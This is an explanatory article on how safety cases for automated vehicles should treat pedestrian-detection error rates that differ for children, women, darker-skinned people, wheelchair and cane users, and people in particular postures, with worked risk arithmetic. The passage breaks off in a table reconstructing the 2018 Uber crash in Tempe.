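# How Safety Cases Should Treat Errors That Fall Unequally on Different Groups

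## What is a safety case, and how does it decide that a risk is acceptable?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and companies that want to run driverless cars on public roads now write them too. The reviewer, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

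Most safety targets for driverless cars cover all road users together, for example as injuries per million kilometres. Suppose a fleet meets such a target and injures fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets, but its camera software is worse at detecting children than adults. Such a gap is realistic. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on thousands of street images, and on average they missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. These were ready-made research models, not complete cars, so the results can't be converted directly into injury rates. Still, a regulator would have to decide whether the fleet's risk is acceptable when the average has improved but children may have gained less than adults, or may even be worse off than before.

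### The parts of a safety case

The definition above follows UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition for Waymo's driverless taxi service. A safety case has five kinds of parts. A claim is a statement the writer sets out to show is true. Evidence, such as test results and engineering analyses, supports the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Context defines the terms and states the conditions under which the claim holds. The software maker Adelard defines an assumption as a supporting proposition that the argument does not itself support.

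Here is a very small example, with invented figures:

- Claim: the car detects a pedestrian in its path early enough to stop.
- Argument: the car needs 25 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so finding people at 40 metres leaves a margin.
- Evidence: in test images of 10,000 people standing 40 metres away, the detector found 9,990.
- Context and assumption: city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h; the people in the test images resemble the people on those streets.

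Without the argument line, the test result would have no stated connection to stopping in time. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), a guide for people who review British trials of automated vehicles, warns that a safety case with no coherent argument is "a mass of information" in which a reviewer cannot find the gaps. A full case arranges many such claims in a tree, with the top claim splitting into narrower ones until each rests on a document. In Zenzic's example, the top claim is that a trial is acceptably safe, and the claims beneath it cover the operation, the vehicle system and security. Further down, the claim that the safety driver can mitigate risks rests on records of driver training. Engineers often draw these trees in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows.

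The assumption in the small example matters for children. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 people in the images are children, and that all ten misses are among them. The detector then misses one child in thirty and no adults, but the evidence line stays the same. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends that safety cases for automated vehicles separate the risk argument, about how the design reduces each danger, from the confidence argument, about why anyone should trust the risk argument. In the example, the stopping distance is fine, and so is the risk argument as far as it goes. The confidence argument is weak, because a count over 10,000 people is much weaker evidence about 300 of them.

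A standing objection to safety cases is that the company writing the case also wants approval. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, since a writer can assemble them after the fact from favourable material, and they give this as one reason for publishing Waymo's approach. This bias can affect how a case treats different groups even when the company acts in good faith. For example, a company that never splits its test results by age can leave out a higher error rate for one age group because it doesn't know about it.

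### Where safety cases came from, and why cars now need them

Safety cases developed in industries where one accident can kill many people. Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, an article from a safety consultancy, traces the idea to the British nuclear industry and an Act of 1965. Safety cases spread further after disasters such as the accident on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reports that the first was to require every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Regulations followed in 1992. The people most at risk on an oil platform are adult workers who have had safety training, but a driverless car can endanger anyone on a city street, including people who never agreed to share the street with it.

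Car regulation has mostly relied instead on tests that a vehicle passes or fails. Such tests suit brakes and headlamps better than driving, because nobody can list in advance everything that will happen on a public road. Loba and colleagues argue that the requirements and tests for an automated vehicle are therefore always incomplete, so test evidence is no longer enough. The manufacturer also needs to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable and that its assumptions still hold once the vehicles are in service.

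In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as the draft's "center of gravity" and notes that the draft set no numerical performance limits. The manufacturer has to propose what counts as safe enough and argue for it.

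### Hazards, risks and the test for accepting them

Safety engineers give a few ordinary words exact meanings, which Favarò and colleagues collect from the international standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that keeps driving towards a person it has not detected. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard causes harm only if somebody is exposed to it and nobody brings it under control in time. If the detector misses a man on the far side of a fence, he is in no danger because the car cannot reach him. If it misses a woman at 60 metres but detects her at 40, the car may still have time to avoid her.

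Safety measures can work at any point along this chain. A developer might improve the detector, add a second type of sensor or make the car slow down where parked vehicles block the view. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the measures are in place.

A manufacturer can also reduce risk by restricting where and when the car drives. The operating domain (in the standards, "operational design domain") is the set of places, speeds, times and weather in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive. According to Sidley, the draft UN rules would also have manufacturers describe the other road users in that domain. The domain determines which groups encounter the car. For example, keeping cars away from school streets at the end of the school day lowers the risk to children without changing the detector.

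The acceptance criterion is the test that a residual risk must pass before the system may be used. It is based on the idea of unreasonable risk, which the standard ISO 26262 defines as risk that people would judge unacceptable in a given context according to "valid societal moral concepts". A safety case therefore ends in a moral judgement, however many calculations it contains, and the definition does not specify whose morals count.

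Most criteria take one of three forms:

- A fixed limit caps the rate of harm, say at one serious injury per ten million kilometres.
- A comparison with a human baseline sets the system's rate of harm against that of human drivers in comparable conditions.
- Reduction as far as reasonably practicable obliges the developer to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than the risk it removes could justify.

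The new UN rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News. Comparing the total harm from automated and human driving is called positive risk balance. Zenzic's guide says British trials should show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. These standards can give different answers about the same car. For example, a fleet could be much safer than human drivers and still lack a cheap sensor that would have prevented half of its remaining injuries.

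A developer can apply any of these tests to everyone together or to one group at a time, and the usual frameworks do not force the choice. Favarò and colleagues sort criteria for driving behaviour along five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be;
- whether the car started the conflict or responded to it;
- which skill is under test, such as avoiding a collision or obeying traffic law;
- whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state;
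- whether the criterion applies to single events or only to totals.

The five listed dimensions do not include who is at risk. The list is meant as a baseline, so a developer could add that as a sixth dimension, but a developer could also cover all five without producing a separate figure for children.

### Unequal errors, unequal risks and unfair risks

Someone who says a driverless car is "worse for children" may mean that its detector misses a larger share of children than of adults. That is an unequal error rate, and a test on labelled images can establish it. They may instead mean that children come to more harm than adults do for each hour they spend near such cars. That is an unequal risk, and establishing it requires knowing what the car does after a miss, how often children are in its path and how badly a collision injures them. Or they may mean that the risk is unfair, in that nobody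 could justify imposing it on children, and measurements can help answer that question but can't settle it alone.

Each of these can occur without the others. A detector that misses more children need not lead to more injured children, if another sensor finds them or the car drives very slowly wherever children are likely to be. A detector could also find old and young adults equally well, yet older adults could still suffer worse injuries because the same collision does more damage to a frail body. That gap in risk would exist with any driver, and a manufacturer arguably does no wrong by failing to eliminate it. A car that puts every group at the same high risk should not be on the road, even though it treats them equally.

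Research on detectors tends to conflate these meanings. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) treats the miss rate as an "intuitive indicator of safety risk" because missing a pedestrian can translate directly into a collision. A miss can lead to a collision, but only through the chain of exposure and lost control. Li and colleagues go further and use "unfairness" for the gap in miss rates itself. This is normal in their field, where "group fairness" means that a model performs equally well for different groups. In a safety case, the same usage would leave out the step from a missed detection to an injury.

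Whether an unequal risk is unfair depends partly on its size, which depends partly on the errors. The natural order is therefore to consider errors first, then injuries, then what a society may ask one group to bear, and finally what the law requires and how to write the safety case.

### How a detector works, and what counts as a miss

A pedestrian detector takes an image and outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence score. A box scored 0.95 almost certainly contains a person, while one scored 0.2 could easily contain a lamp post. The developer sets a threshold, and the system ignores any box that scores below it. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed people but more false alarms, and a false alarm may make the car brake hard when no one is there.

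To test a detector, people first draw a box around each pedestrian in the images, and a program then compares the detector's boxes with theirs. The usual measure is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Li and colleagues follow the standard rule that a pedestrian counts as found if this ratio is above 50%, and as missed otherwise.

So a detector can output a box near a person and still be counted as missing them. A box of the right size fails if it sits more than a third of its width to one side. The rule is also harder on people who appear small in the image because they are short or far away. If a box of the right size is ten pixels too far to the left, a person 60 pixels wide still has an overlap of 71% and counts as found, while a person 25 pixels wide has an overlap of only 43% and counts as missed.

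The miss rate is the share of people present in the test images whom the detector fails to find:

miss rate = people missed ÷ (people found + people missed)

If a set of images contains 100 children and the detector finds 56 of them, the miss rate for children is 44%. False alarms do not affect this rate. Li and colleagues followed common practice and counted only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, partly because a person labelling the images can judge age and sex reliably only in such cases. Their miss rates therefore largely exclude people who are harder to see, such as a child half hidden behind a parked van.

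## Which pedestrians do detectors miss more often?

Every detector that Li and colleagues tested missed a larger share of children than of adults. There is less evidence on other groups, and the best-known figure on skin tone did not hold up when Li and colleagues revised their study. They first published their results in 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* and revised them in 2024 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The revision changed the figures for four of the eight detectors, which slightly affected the findings on children but greatly affected those on skin tone.

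### Age and sex

The team took 8,311 street photographs from four collections that researchers use to test driving software, three from European cities and one from American cities. Four of the detectors were general-purpose programs that also recognise cars and traffic lights, and four specialised in pedestrians. The photographs didn't come with the pedestrians' ages, so two people judged from appearance whether each pedestrian was a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled 19,524 adults and only 591 children.

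These detectors are now outdated. The oldest, Faster R-CNN, dates from 2015, and its miss rate can't be taken as that of a car on the road in 2026. The tests are still useful because they show a pattern in the misses and suggest possible causes.

Behind the average gap between children and adults are very different detectors, and how unequal each one looks depends on the arithmetic.

| Detector | Children missed | Adults missed | Difference | Ratio |
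|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 26.06% | 5.24% | 20.8 points | 5.0 |
| PRNet | 61.25% | 44.69% | 16.6 points | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 43.89% | 23.75% | 20.1 points | 1.8 |

The gap between children's and adults' miss rates is larger for Faster R-CNN than for PRNet when measured as a difference, and much larger when measured as a ratio. Yet Faster R-CNN missed 26 children in every 100, while PRNet missed 61. A developer who replaced Faster R-CNN with PRNet would narrow the gap on both measures but miss many more adults and children. PRNet is the more unequal detector if one compares the
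 shares of people found instead. The share of children it found was 70% of the share of adults it found, compared with 78% for Faster R-CNN. A gap therefore means little unless the miss rates of both groups are reported with it.

Miss rates such as 43.89% also depend on the confidence threshold at which the detectors are run. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested ALFNet, one of the same eight detectors, at four thresholds on a much larger set of images. ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when boxes of any confidence counted, 34% at a threshold of 0.25 and 61% at 0.75.

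The direction of the age gap is much more stable than its size. In the first version of the study, detectors missed children more often than adults in all 32 combinations of detector and photograph collection, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of them. To check whether the shortage of children in the test had distorted the result, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for the revision with random samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults. Faster R-CNN's gap stayed at about 21 points throughout, and PRNet's ranged from 17 to 19. Because this check covers only the test photographs, it doesn't rule out a separate possible cause, which is that the detectors had seen too few children in training.

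Earlier detectors had the same weakness. According to Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the 2019 study *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* found that detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often mainly because children are smaller. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and detectors have trouble with small objects, which show less detail. When the team plotted the sizes of the bounding boxes, the boxes around children tended to be small, and so did the boxes around pedestrians the detectors had missed. This similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't show that size explains the difference in miss rates. A stronger test would compare children and adults who are equally tall in the image and measure how much of the difference remains.

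If size alone explained the gap, we could express it as a distance. In a photograph, a 1.2-metre child standing 20 metres away looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult standing 30 metres away, so the car would have to be a third closer to detect the child than to detect the adult. The car in the previous section's example needed 25 metres to stop and detected people at 40 metres. If 40 metres is its range for an adult, its range for this child would be about 27 metres, which would reduce the margin for stopping from 15 metres to about 2.

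The same geometry affects the study's sample, which includes only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. A child drops below that height at a distance where an adult is still above it, so the sample includes adults at distances where a child would have been excluded. A stopping calculation needs a comparison at equal distances, which might well show a gap wider than 20 points.

Darkness made detection worse for everyone. The clearest figures are for the four pedestrian-specific detectors, whose overall miss rates for children are identical in both versions of the study. On average, these four missed 49% of children and 29% of adults by day, and 80% of children and 63% of adults at night. One of them, PRNet, missed 93% of children at night. The night figures for children are rough because they are based on only 71 children, 68 of them from a single collection. For these four detectors, the gap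 between children and adults was no wider at night (18 points, against 20 by day), although the revised study found a larger average gap in the dark across all eight detectors. Rain raised the miss rate by about 11 points for both groups and left the gap at 21 points.

Overall, detectors missed women only slightly more often than men, by 1.19 points in the revised results from Khoshkdahan and colleagues. The four pedestrian-specific detectors showed no real difference by day, but at night their miss rate averaged about 4 points higher for women. In the first version of the study, all eight detectors did worse on women at night. Size is a less obvious explanation for the night-time gap, since it would apply by day as well. Differences in clothing could play a part, but the study did not label clothing.

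### Skin tone

King's College London's press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (23 August 2023) announced the first version's results. It reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for darker-skinned ones, and that the bias grew in poor light. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, said that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems and so very probably have the same problem.

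The 7.5-point gap is the difference between the average miss rates of eight detectors, 38.58% for darker-skinned people and 31.05% for lighter-skinned people. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of it. YOLOX missed 38.78% of darker-skinned people and 8.08% of lighter-skinned people, while RetinaNet missed 38.78% and 10.76%. The other six ranged from 3.4 points worse for darker-skinned people to 2.7 points better. Without YOLOX and RetinaNet, the average gap would have been about a quarter of a point.

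In the revised study, the detectors missed slightly more of the lighter-skinned people, reversing the earlier gap, but the difference of 0.44 percentage points is not statistically significant. YOLOX now missed fewer than 5% of darker-skinned people at every level of image contrast. Miss rates still differed by skin tone for some individual detectors. In dry weather, CSP's miss rate was 4 points higher for darker-skinned people, while RetinaNet's was nearly 3 points lower.

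The change between the two versions came from the four general-purpose detectors. All four have new miss rates for children, with YOLOX's falling from 52.96% to 42.47%, while the rates for the four pedestrian-specific detectors are identical in both versions. Li and colleagues ran the general-purpose detectors through one software toolkit, MMDetection, and evidently reran or rescored them for the revision. The original pattern looks like a fault in the testing, because two different detectors missed exactly the same share of darker-skinned people, while two others from the same toolkit missed only about 4%. Lost output for a batch of photographs could have caused this, though the figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

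The correction undermines both the headline and the press release's explanation of the gap. The release named a shortage of darker-skinned people in training images as a major cause, which sounds plausible, but the gap later disappeared. The claim about poor light is also weaker. At the lowest level of contrast, the revised detectors missed 44.75% of lighter-skinned people and 44.02% of darker-skinned people.

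Earlier evidence of a skin-tone gap, from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), concerned something slightly different. The researchers sorted pedestrians into a lighter group (types 1 to 3) and a darker group (types 4 to 6) on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how skin reacts to sunlight. The photographs came from BDD100K, the American collection that Li and colleagues later used. Crowd workers labelled people in the training images, and the researchers labelled a separate test set of 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. They used only large, clear figures, with boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, because labels for smaller ones proved unreliable.

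Wilson and colleagues did not report miss rates. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding more people with fewer false alarms across the whole range of thresholds. They also tried two rules for how closely a box must fit. These are the averages for eight ready-made detectors:

| Overlap required | Lighter-skinned people | Darker-skinned people |
|---|---|---|
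| 50% (the usual rule) | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 |

Under the usual rule, the detectors found darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people about equally well. The 11-point gap appears only under the strict rule, where a box of the right size fails if it sits more than a seventh of its width to one side. So the detectors drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people, which could matter if a car uses the box to judge where somebody is standing. This is a different problem from failing to detect the person, and it fits quite well with the revised result of Li and colleagues.

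Partly hidden pedestrians did not explain the gap. When the researchers excluded them, the strict-rule gap rose slightly, to 12.5 points. Darkness did not explain it either. A detector trained on the BDD100K images scored higher for lighter-skinned people by day and for darker-skinned people at night. The night result rests on only 15 darker-skinned pedestrians, so it shows very little by itself.

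Wilson and colleagues also tested the idea that detectors perform worse on a group because it is rarer in the training images. Training adjusts a detector to reduce a total penalty for its errors. A group with 3.5 times as many examples contributes up to 3.5 times as much to that total, so improving detection of that group can reduce the total more. They raised the penalty for errors on darker-skinned people to 2, 3, 5 and 10 times its normal weight and retrained the detector from scratch each time. With triple weight, the strict-rule score for darker-skinned people rose from 53.5 to 58.3. The score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4, so the gap only narrowed from 6.3 points to 5.1, and heavier weights did no better.

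Helping the smaller group did not worsen detection of the larger one, which is good news. But the result only weakly supports the theory that neglect caused the gap, because the extra weight may simply have shifted training toward detecting people of any kind, relative to everything else in the picture.

Another weakness of the study is that the scores for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points either way, by the researchers' estimate, which is more than the gap itself. The researchers point out that the gap recurred in the larger training set and across many models, but the models were all tested on the same people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

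Differences in labelling are another possible cause. In BDD100K a person's box often includes an umbrella or a suitcase, but in MS COCO, which was used to train the ready-made detectors, these are labelled as separate objects. A detector trained on one dataset will therefore draw boxes that fit the other's labels badly. If one group in the photographs carried more things, its boxes would fit worse for reasons unrelated to skin tone. Nobody has shown that this happened, but for one of the detectors the strict-rule gap was 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K.

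The two skin-tone studies are also not fully independent. Li and colleagues used the 3,513 people whom Wilson's crowd workers had labelled, so any errors in those labels affect both studies.

Later papers still repeat the older claim. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Wilson's study for a higher miss rate among darker-skinned pedestrians, but the study did not measure miss rates. They also cite it for 2.8% lower precision "in low-light conditions". That 2.8-point gap is for all lighting conditions together, and at night precision was higher for darker-skinned pedestrians.

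### Wheelchair and cane users

In her essays and talks, Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, describes how models meant to guide automated vehicles responded to a friend who moves backwards in her wheelchair by pushing with her feet. By her account, the models would have driven into the friend. She says that after developers trained them on more images of wheelchair users, the models made the same error with greater confidence.

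This is testimony about one person and unnamed models, so it can't provide a miss rate. It does suggest how extra data could make predictions worse. If nearly all the wheelchair users in the new images travel in the direction they face, a model may predict with more confidence that everyone in a wheelchair does, and so wrongly predict that this woman is moving out of the car's path. This could happen even if the detector finds her.

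The other story is about a delivery robot in Pittsburgh in October 2019. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the robot waited on a kerb ramp and blocked a doctoral student in a wheelchair from getting off the road. She reported having to wait in moving traffic. The operator, Starship Technologies, paused its service there. The problem was where the robot stood, so a better detector might not have helped.

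Measurements for pedestrians with disabilities are scarce because few photographs include them. Zhang and colleagues found no people with disabilities in the large image collections that researchers use to train detectors. *DiverSim*, which presents a tool for generating simulated pedestrians, also describes users of mobility aids as often underrepresented. Li and colleagues left disability out of their test because it is hard to label consistently from a car's camera. Researchers have therefore had to make their own images.

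Zhang and colleagues used a driving simulator to produce 72,000 images containing 18,803 wheelchair users and 25,575 blind or partially sighted cane users. They added wheelchairs and canes to the simulator and programmed the simulated people to move realistically with them. They also gathered 383 real images, mostly from YouTube videos, with 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users. The detector, Mask R-CNN, had to trace each person's outline, which is harder than drawing a box around them. A low score can mean that it traced the outline poorly or missed the person altogether.

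In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) used a camera on a four-metre pole to film graduate students acting as users of wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal. They trained seven detectors on some of the footage and tested them on other stretches of it. YOLOX had the best overall score.

The table gives average precision for both projects. Scores can be compared within a row but not between PMMA and X-World, because the two projects set different tasks.

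| Test | Ordinary pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-World, simulated images, before extra training | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| X-World, simulated images, after training on simulated images | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| X-World, real images, before extra training | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| X-World, real images, after training on simulated and real images | 38.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 |
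| PMMA, YOLOX, after training on PMMA | 44.1 | 72.2 | 8.8 |

Without extra training, the X-World detector did far worse on wheelchair users than on anyone else. A person in a wheelchair has a different outline from a person walking, and the chair hides part of the body. Training on simulated images more than tripled the score for wheelchair users and doubled the score for ordinary pedestrians. As with children, whether the gap narrowed depends on how it is measured. The wheelchair score rose from about 30% of the ordinary score to 50%, but the difference between them grew from 21 to 32 points.

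Further training on simulated images alone made a detector worse at finding wheelchair users in real images, lowering its score from 22.5 to 5.1. Training on real images instead raised the score to 28.2, and training on both raised it to 30.3, so simulated images helped a little as a supplement to real ones. Scores for ordinary pedestrians and cane users fell, but part of that drop may have come from a harder task, because the retrained detector also had to classify each person it found.

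On PMMA, by contrast, all seven detectors scored higher on people alone in wheelchairs than on ordinary pedestrians, and six of the seven did worst on cane users. The wheelchair scores show that a detector can learn to recognise wheelchairs well when it has enough examples. But Liu and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on footage of three wheelchairs, filmed in one car park on one day. In the X-World simulation, the wheelchair score dropped from 38.0 to 26.0 when the test used mobility aid designs that the detector had not been trained on. The PMMA detectors might also score lower on an unfamiliar powered chair, or on somebody who sits or moves differently from the students who were filmed.

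The low cane scores also need care. A cane is thin and easy to overlook, so the detectors often labelled cane users as ordinary pedestrians, which counts as an error in the PMMA scores. This error may be harmless if the car brakes for any pedestrian, but it matters more if the car should allow extra time for someone who walks slowly or can't see it coming. To interpret a low score, one has to know whether the detector missed the person or only the cane.

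Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their detector could find the cane itself, and it scored below 2 out of 100 in every version. They opened the task to other teams as a competition, and the best result by May 2023 was about 8%, according to *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023).

### Posture, hidden legs and newer detectors

Some of the largest gaps are related to how a person is standing. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12 from 2025, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. That is nearly ten times as many people as Li and colleagues labelled by age. A program worked out each person's posture from existing annotations, which marked 17 points on the body, such as the knees and elbows, and whether each was visible.

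At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together than for people with open or bent legs. People with straight, closed legs are usually standing still, perhaps at a crossing. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. This is a concern because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

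Hidden body parts mattered more. When a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, the miss rate was on average 21.1 points higher than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. The detectors apparently rely heavily on legs. Parked cars hide an adult's legs and may hide most of a small child. A seated wheelchair user's legs also look different from those of someone walking, which may partly explain the low X-World scores, although neither team tested that.

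Khoshkdahan and colleagues also repeated every comparison using only people at least 110 pixels tall, a check on size that would be very useful for children. All the gaps kept their direction, and those for posture and viewing angle changed by less than 1.5 points on average, so size in the image does not explain these gaps.

How a detector was trained seems to have mattered more than how new its design was. When a pedestrian's left ankle was hidden, the miss rate of the larger ready-made YOLOv12 rose by 32.9 points. The rise was only 6.4 points for Cascade R-CNN, an older design in a version trained for pedestrians, which also had the lowest overall miss rate of the eight detectors. When the team trained the smaller YOLOv12 further on pedestrian images, its gap for hidden ankles fell from 32.7 points to 20.9, but its gap between side views and back views grew from 3.7 points to 7.9. A developer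 who checked only for hidden legs would have seen the improvement and missed the wider gap between views.

All these results come from ordinary cameras, but many driverless cars also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it less. Size still matters, because a child reflects fewer pulses than an adult at the same distance. Thermal cameras detect body heat, so they can also work in the dark. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) uses them at traffic lights to help people who need more time to cross. It also describes an earlier dataset of more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. A camera fixed at a junction has a different view from one on a moving car, so a good result there would need to be repeated on the road.

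The table rates the evidence on each group, for camera-based research detectors only.

| Group | Finding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Children | All eight detectors missed more children than adults, on average 43.89% against 23.75% | Strong on direction; the size of the gap varies with detector, threshold and distance |
| Children at night | Four pedestrian-specific detectors missed 80%, against 63% of adults | Weak to moderate: 71 children |
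| Women | About 1 point more missed than men overall, and about 4 points at night in four detectors | Moderate overall; weaker on the night gap, whose cause is unknown |
| Darker-skinned people | No significant difference in misses after the revision by Li and colleagues; less accurate boxes in the test by Wilson and colleagues | Moderate against a large average gap in misses; weak on box accuracy, with 100 people |
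| Wheelchair users | Very low scores before extra training in Zhang and colleagues; high scores on familiar wheelchairs in Liu and colleagues | Moderate that untrained detectors do badly; weak on how far training carries over |
| Cane users | Detectors often took them for ordinary pedestrians | Moderate on the confusion; weak on how many go undetected |
| People standing still, seen from the side or with hidden legs | Miss rates higher by roughly 7, 3 to 6 and 21 points in Khoshkdahan and colleagues | Strong: 194,909 pedestrians, and the gaps persist among larger figures |

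## Does a higher miss rate mean a higher risk of injury?

A higher miss rate tends to raise the risk of injury, but nobody can calculate by how much from the miss rate alone. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults in still photographs. But a moving car takes many pictures of the same person, usually has other sensors, and poses no danger to most people around it.

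### The chain from a miss to an injury

A missed detection injures somebody only if several other things also go wrong. The person and the car must be on course to meet, which we can call an encounter. The car must then fail to detect the person early enough to react, nobody else must prevent the collision, and the collision must be hard enough to cause serious harm. For each hour that members of a group spend near the cars, their risk is:

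group risk = (encounters per hour × chance of no detection in time × chance of a collision if undetected × chance of serious injury in a collision) + serious injuries per hour despite timely detection

The last term covers people the car detects but still hits because it mispredicts their movements, responds badly or has too little room to stop.

Some invented figures show how much that term can matter. Suppose adults and children each have 1,000 encounters with the cars per million hours. The car fails to detect 1 adult in 1,000 in time and 2 children in 1,000. Half of these failures end in a collision, and one collision in five causes a serious injury. Missed detections then cause 0.1 serious injuries to adults per million hours and 0.2 to children. Suppose also that serious injuries that happen despite detection add another 0.4 for adults and 1.0 for children, who more often run out at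 the last moment. The total is then 0.5 for adults and 1.2 for children. If the developer closed the detection gap, the children's total would fall only to 1.1.

With other figures, missed detections would have the largest effect. A developer therefore needs an estimate of every factor for each group, but published detector tests cover only part of one factor.

### One missed picture or ten

Tests on photographs measure how often a detector misses a person in a single picture, or frame. A car whose camera takes ten frames a second has ten chances each second to detect the same person. Tracking software links detections from frame to frame, so the car can estimate where the person is heading and keep their position in memory through a brief miss.

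How much the extra frames help depends on whether the misses are independent. If they are, and the miss rate per frame is 0.24 for adults and 0.44 for children, the chance of missing a person in all ten frames is 0.24¹⁰ (about 1 in 1.6 million) for an adult and 0.44¹⁰ (about 1 in 3,700) for a child. Both chances are small, but the child's is about 430 times the adult's.

At the other extreme, the detector misses a given person in every frame or in none. Having ten frames then doesn't reduce the chances of missing the person, which stay at 24% and 44%, a ratio of 1.8. The table also shows two cases in between.

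| Assumption | Adults not found | Children not found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent frames; one detection is enough | 0.00006% | 0.027% | 430 |
| Independent frames; the tracker needs at least three detections | 0.03% | 2.4% | 77 |
| All-or-nothing for 1% of people, independent frames for the rest; one detection is enough | 0.24% | 0.47% | 1.9 |
| All-or-nothing for everyone | 24% | 44% | 1.8 |

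The same two miss rates are therefore compatible with a gap of 0.03 or 20 percentage points, and with a ratio of 1.8 or 430. Even when the all-or-nothing people make up only 1% of each group, they account for nearly all the people the detector never finds.

Real misses probably fall somewhere between the extremes. Many of their likely causes last longer than a second, such as darkness, a parked car hiding someone's legs or a person standing still. Others change quickly, such as the position of a pedestrian's legs with each step and how large the person looks as the car approaches. Still photographs can't show how long misses last, so a developer would have to run the detector on video and count how often it misses the same child for a second or more.

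### Several sensors

The industry usually replies to studies of camera detectors that driverless cars do not rely on cameras alone. Most driverless taxis also carry lidar and radar. Jie Zhang, who worked on the study with Li, answered that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems. But that is an inference about cameras, and it doesn't show how often a car using all its sensors misses a child.

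A second sensor reduces the number of misses, but it may not reduce the ratio between groups. Suppose a camera misses 24% of adults and 44% of children, while lidar independently misses 5% of each. Together they miss 1.2% of adults and 2.2% of children, so the gap shrinks to one percentage point but the ratio stays at 1.8. If lidar instead misses 10% of children because they reflect fewer pulses, the pair misses 4.4% of children and the ratio rises to 3.7. The sensors may also fail together, since a parked van can hide a small child from both.

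So the industry's reply is plausible about overall safety, but the question about children remains open. A company could answer that question by publishing miss rates for its complete set of sensors, split by group and measured over whole encounters.

### Speed and frailty

Speed affects both the chance of a collision and the harm it does. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs only 36% as much at 30 km/h as at 50. Slowing down also helps most when the car detects someone late. In the earlier example, the car needed 25 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and a child detectable only from about 27 metres had a margin of 2 metres. From 30 km/h the same car would stop within 15 metres, giving the child a margin of at least 12. The detector's miss rates would be as unequal as before, but the difference would matter much less.

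The same collision does more harm to a frail person, and it can also do more harm to a short one. The front of a tall car may hit a small child in the chest or head but an adult lower down. Equal numbers of collisions can therefore cause unequal numbers of serious injuries, so a developer who wants to equalise the risk may have to make the car avoid frail people more reliably than others.

### A pedestrian the car had detected

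The best-documented death involving an automated test car happened after the car had detected the pedestrian. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it recorded no sensor failure. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

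| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
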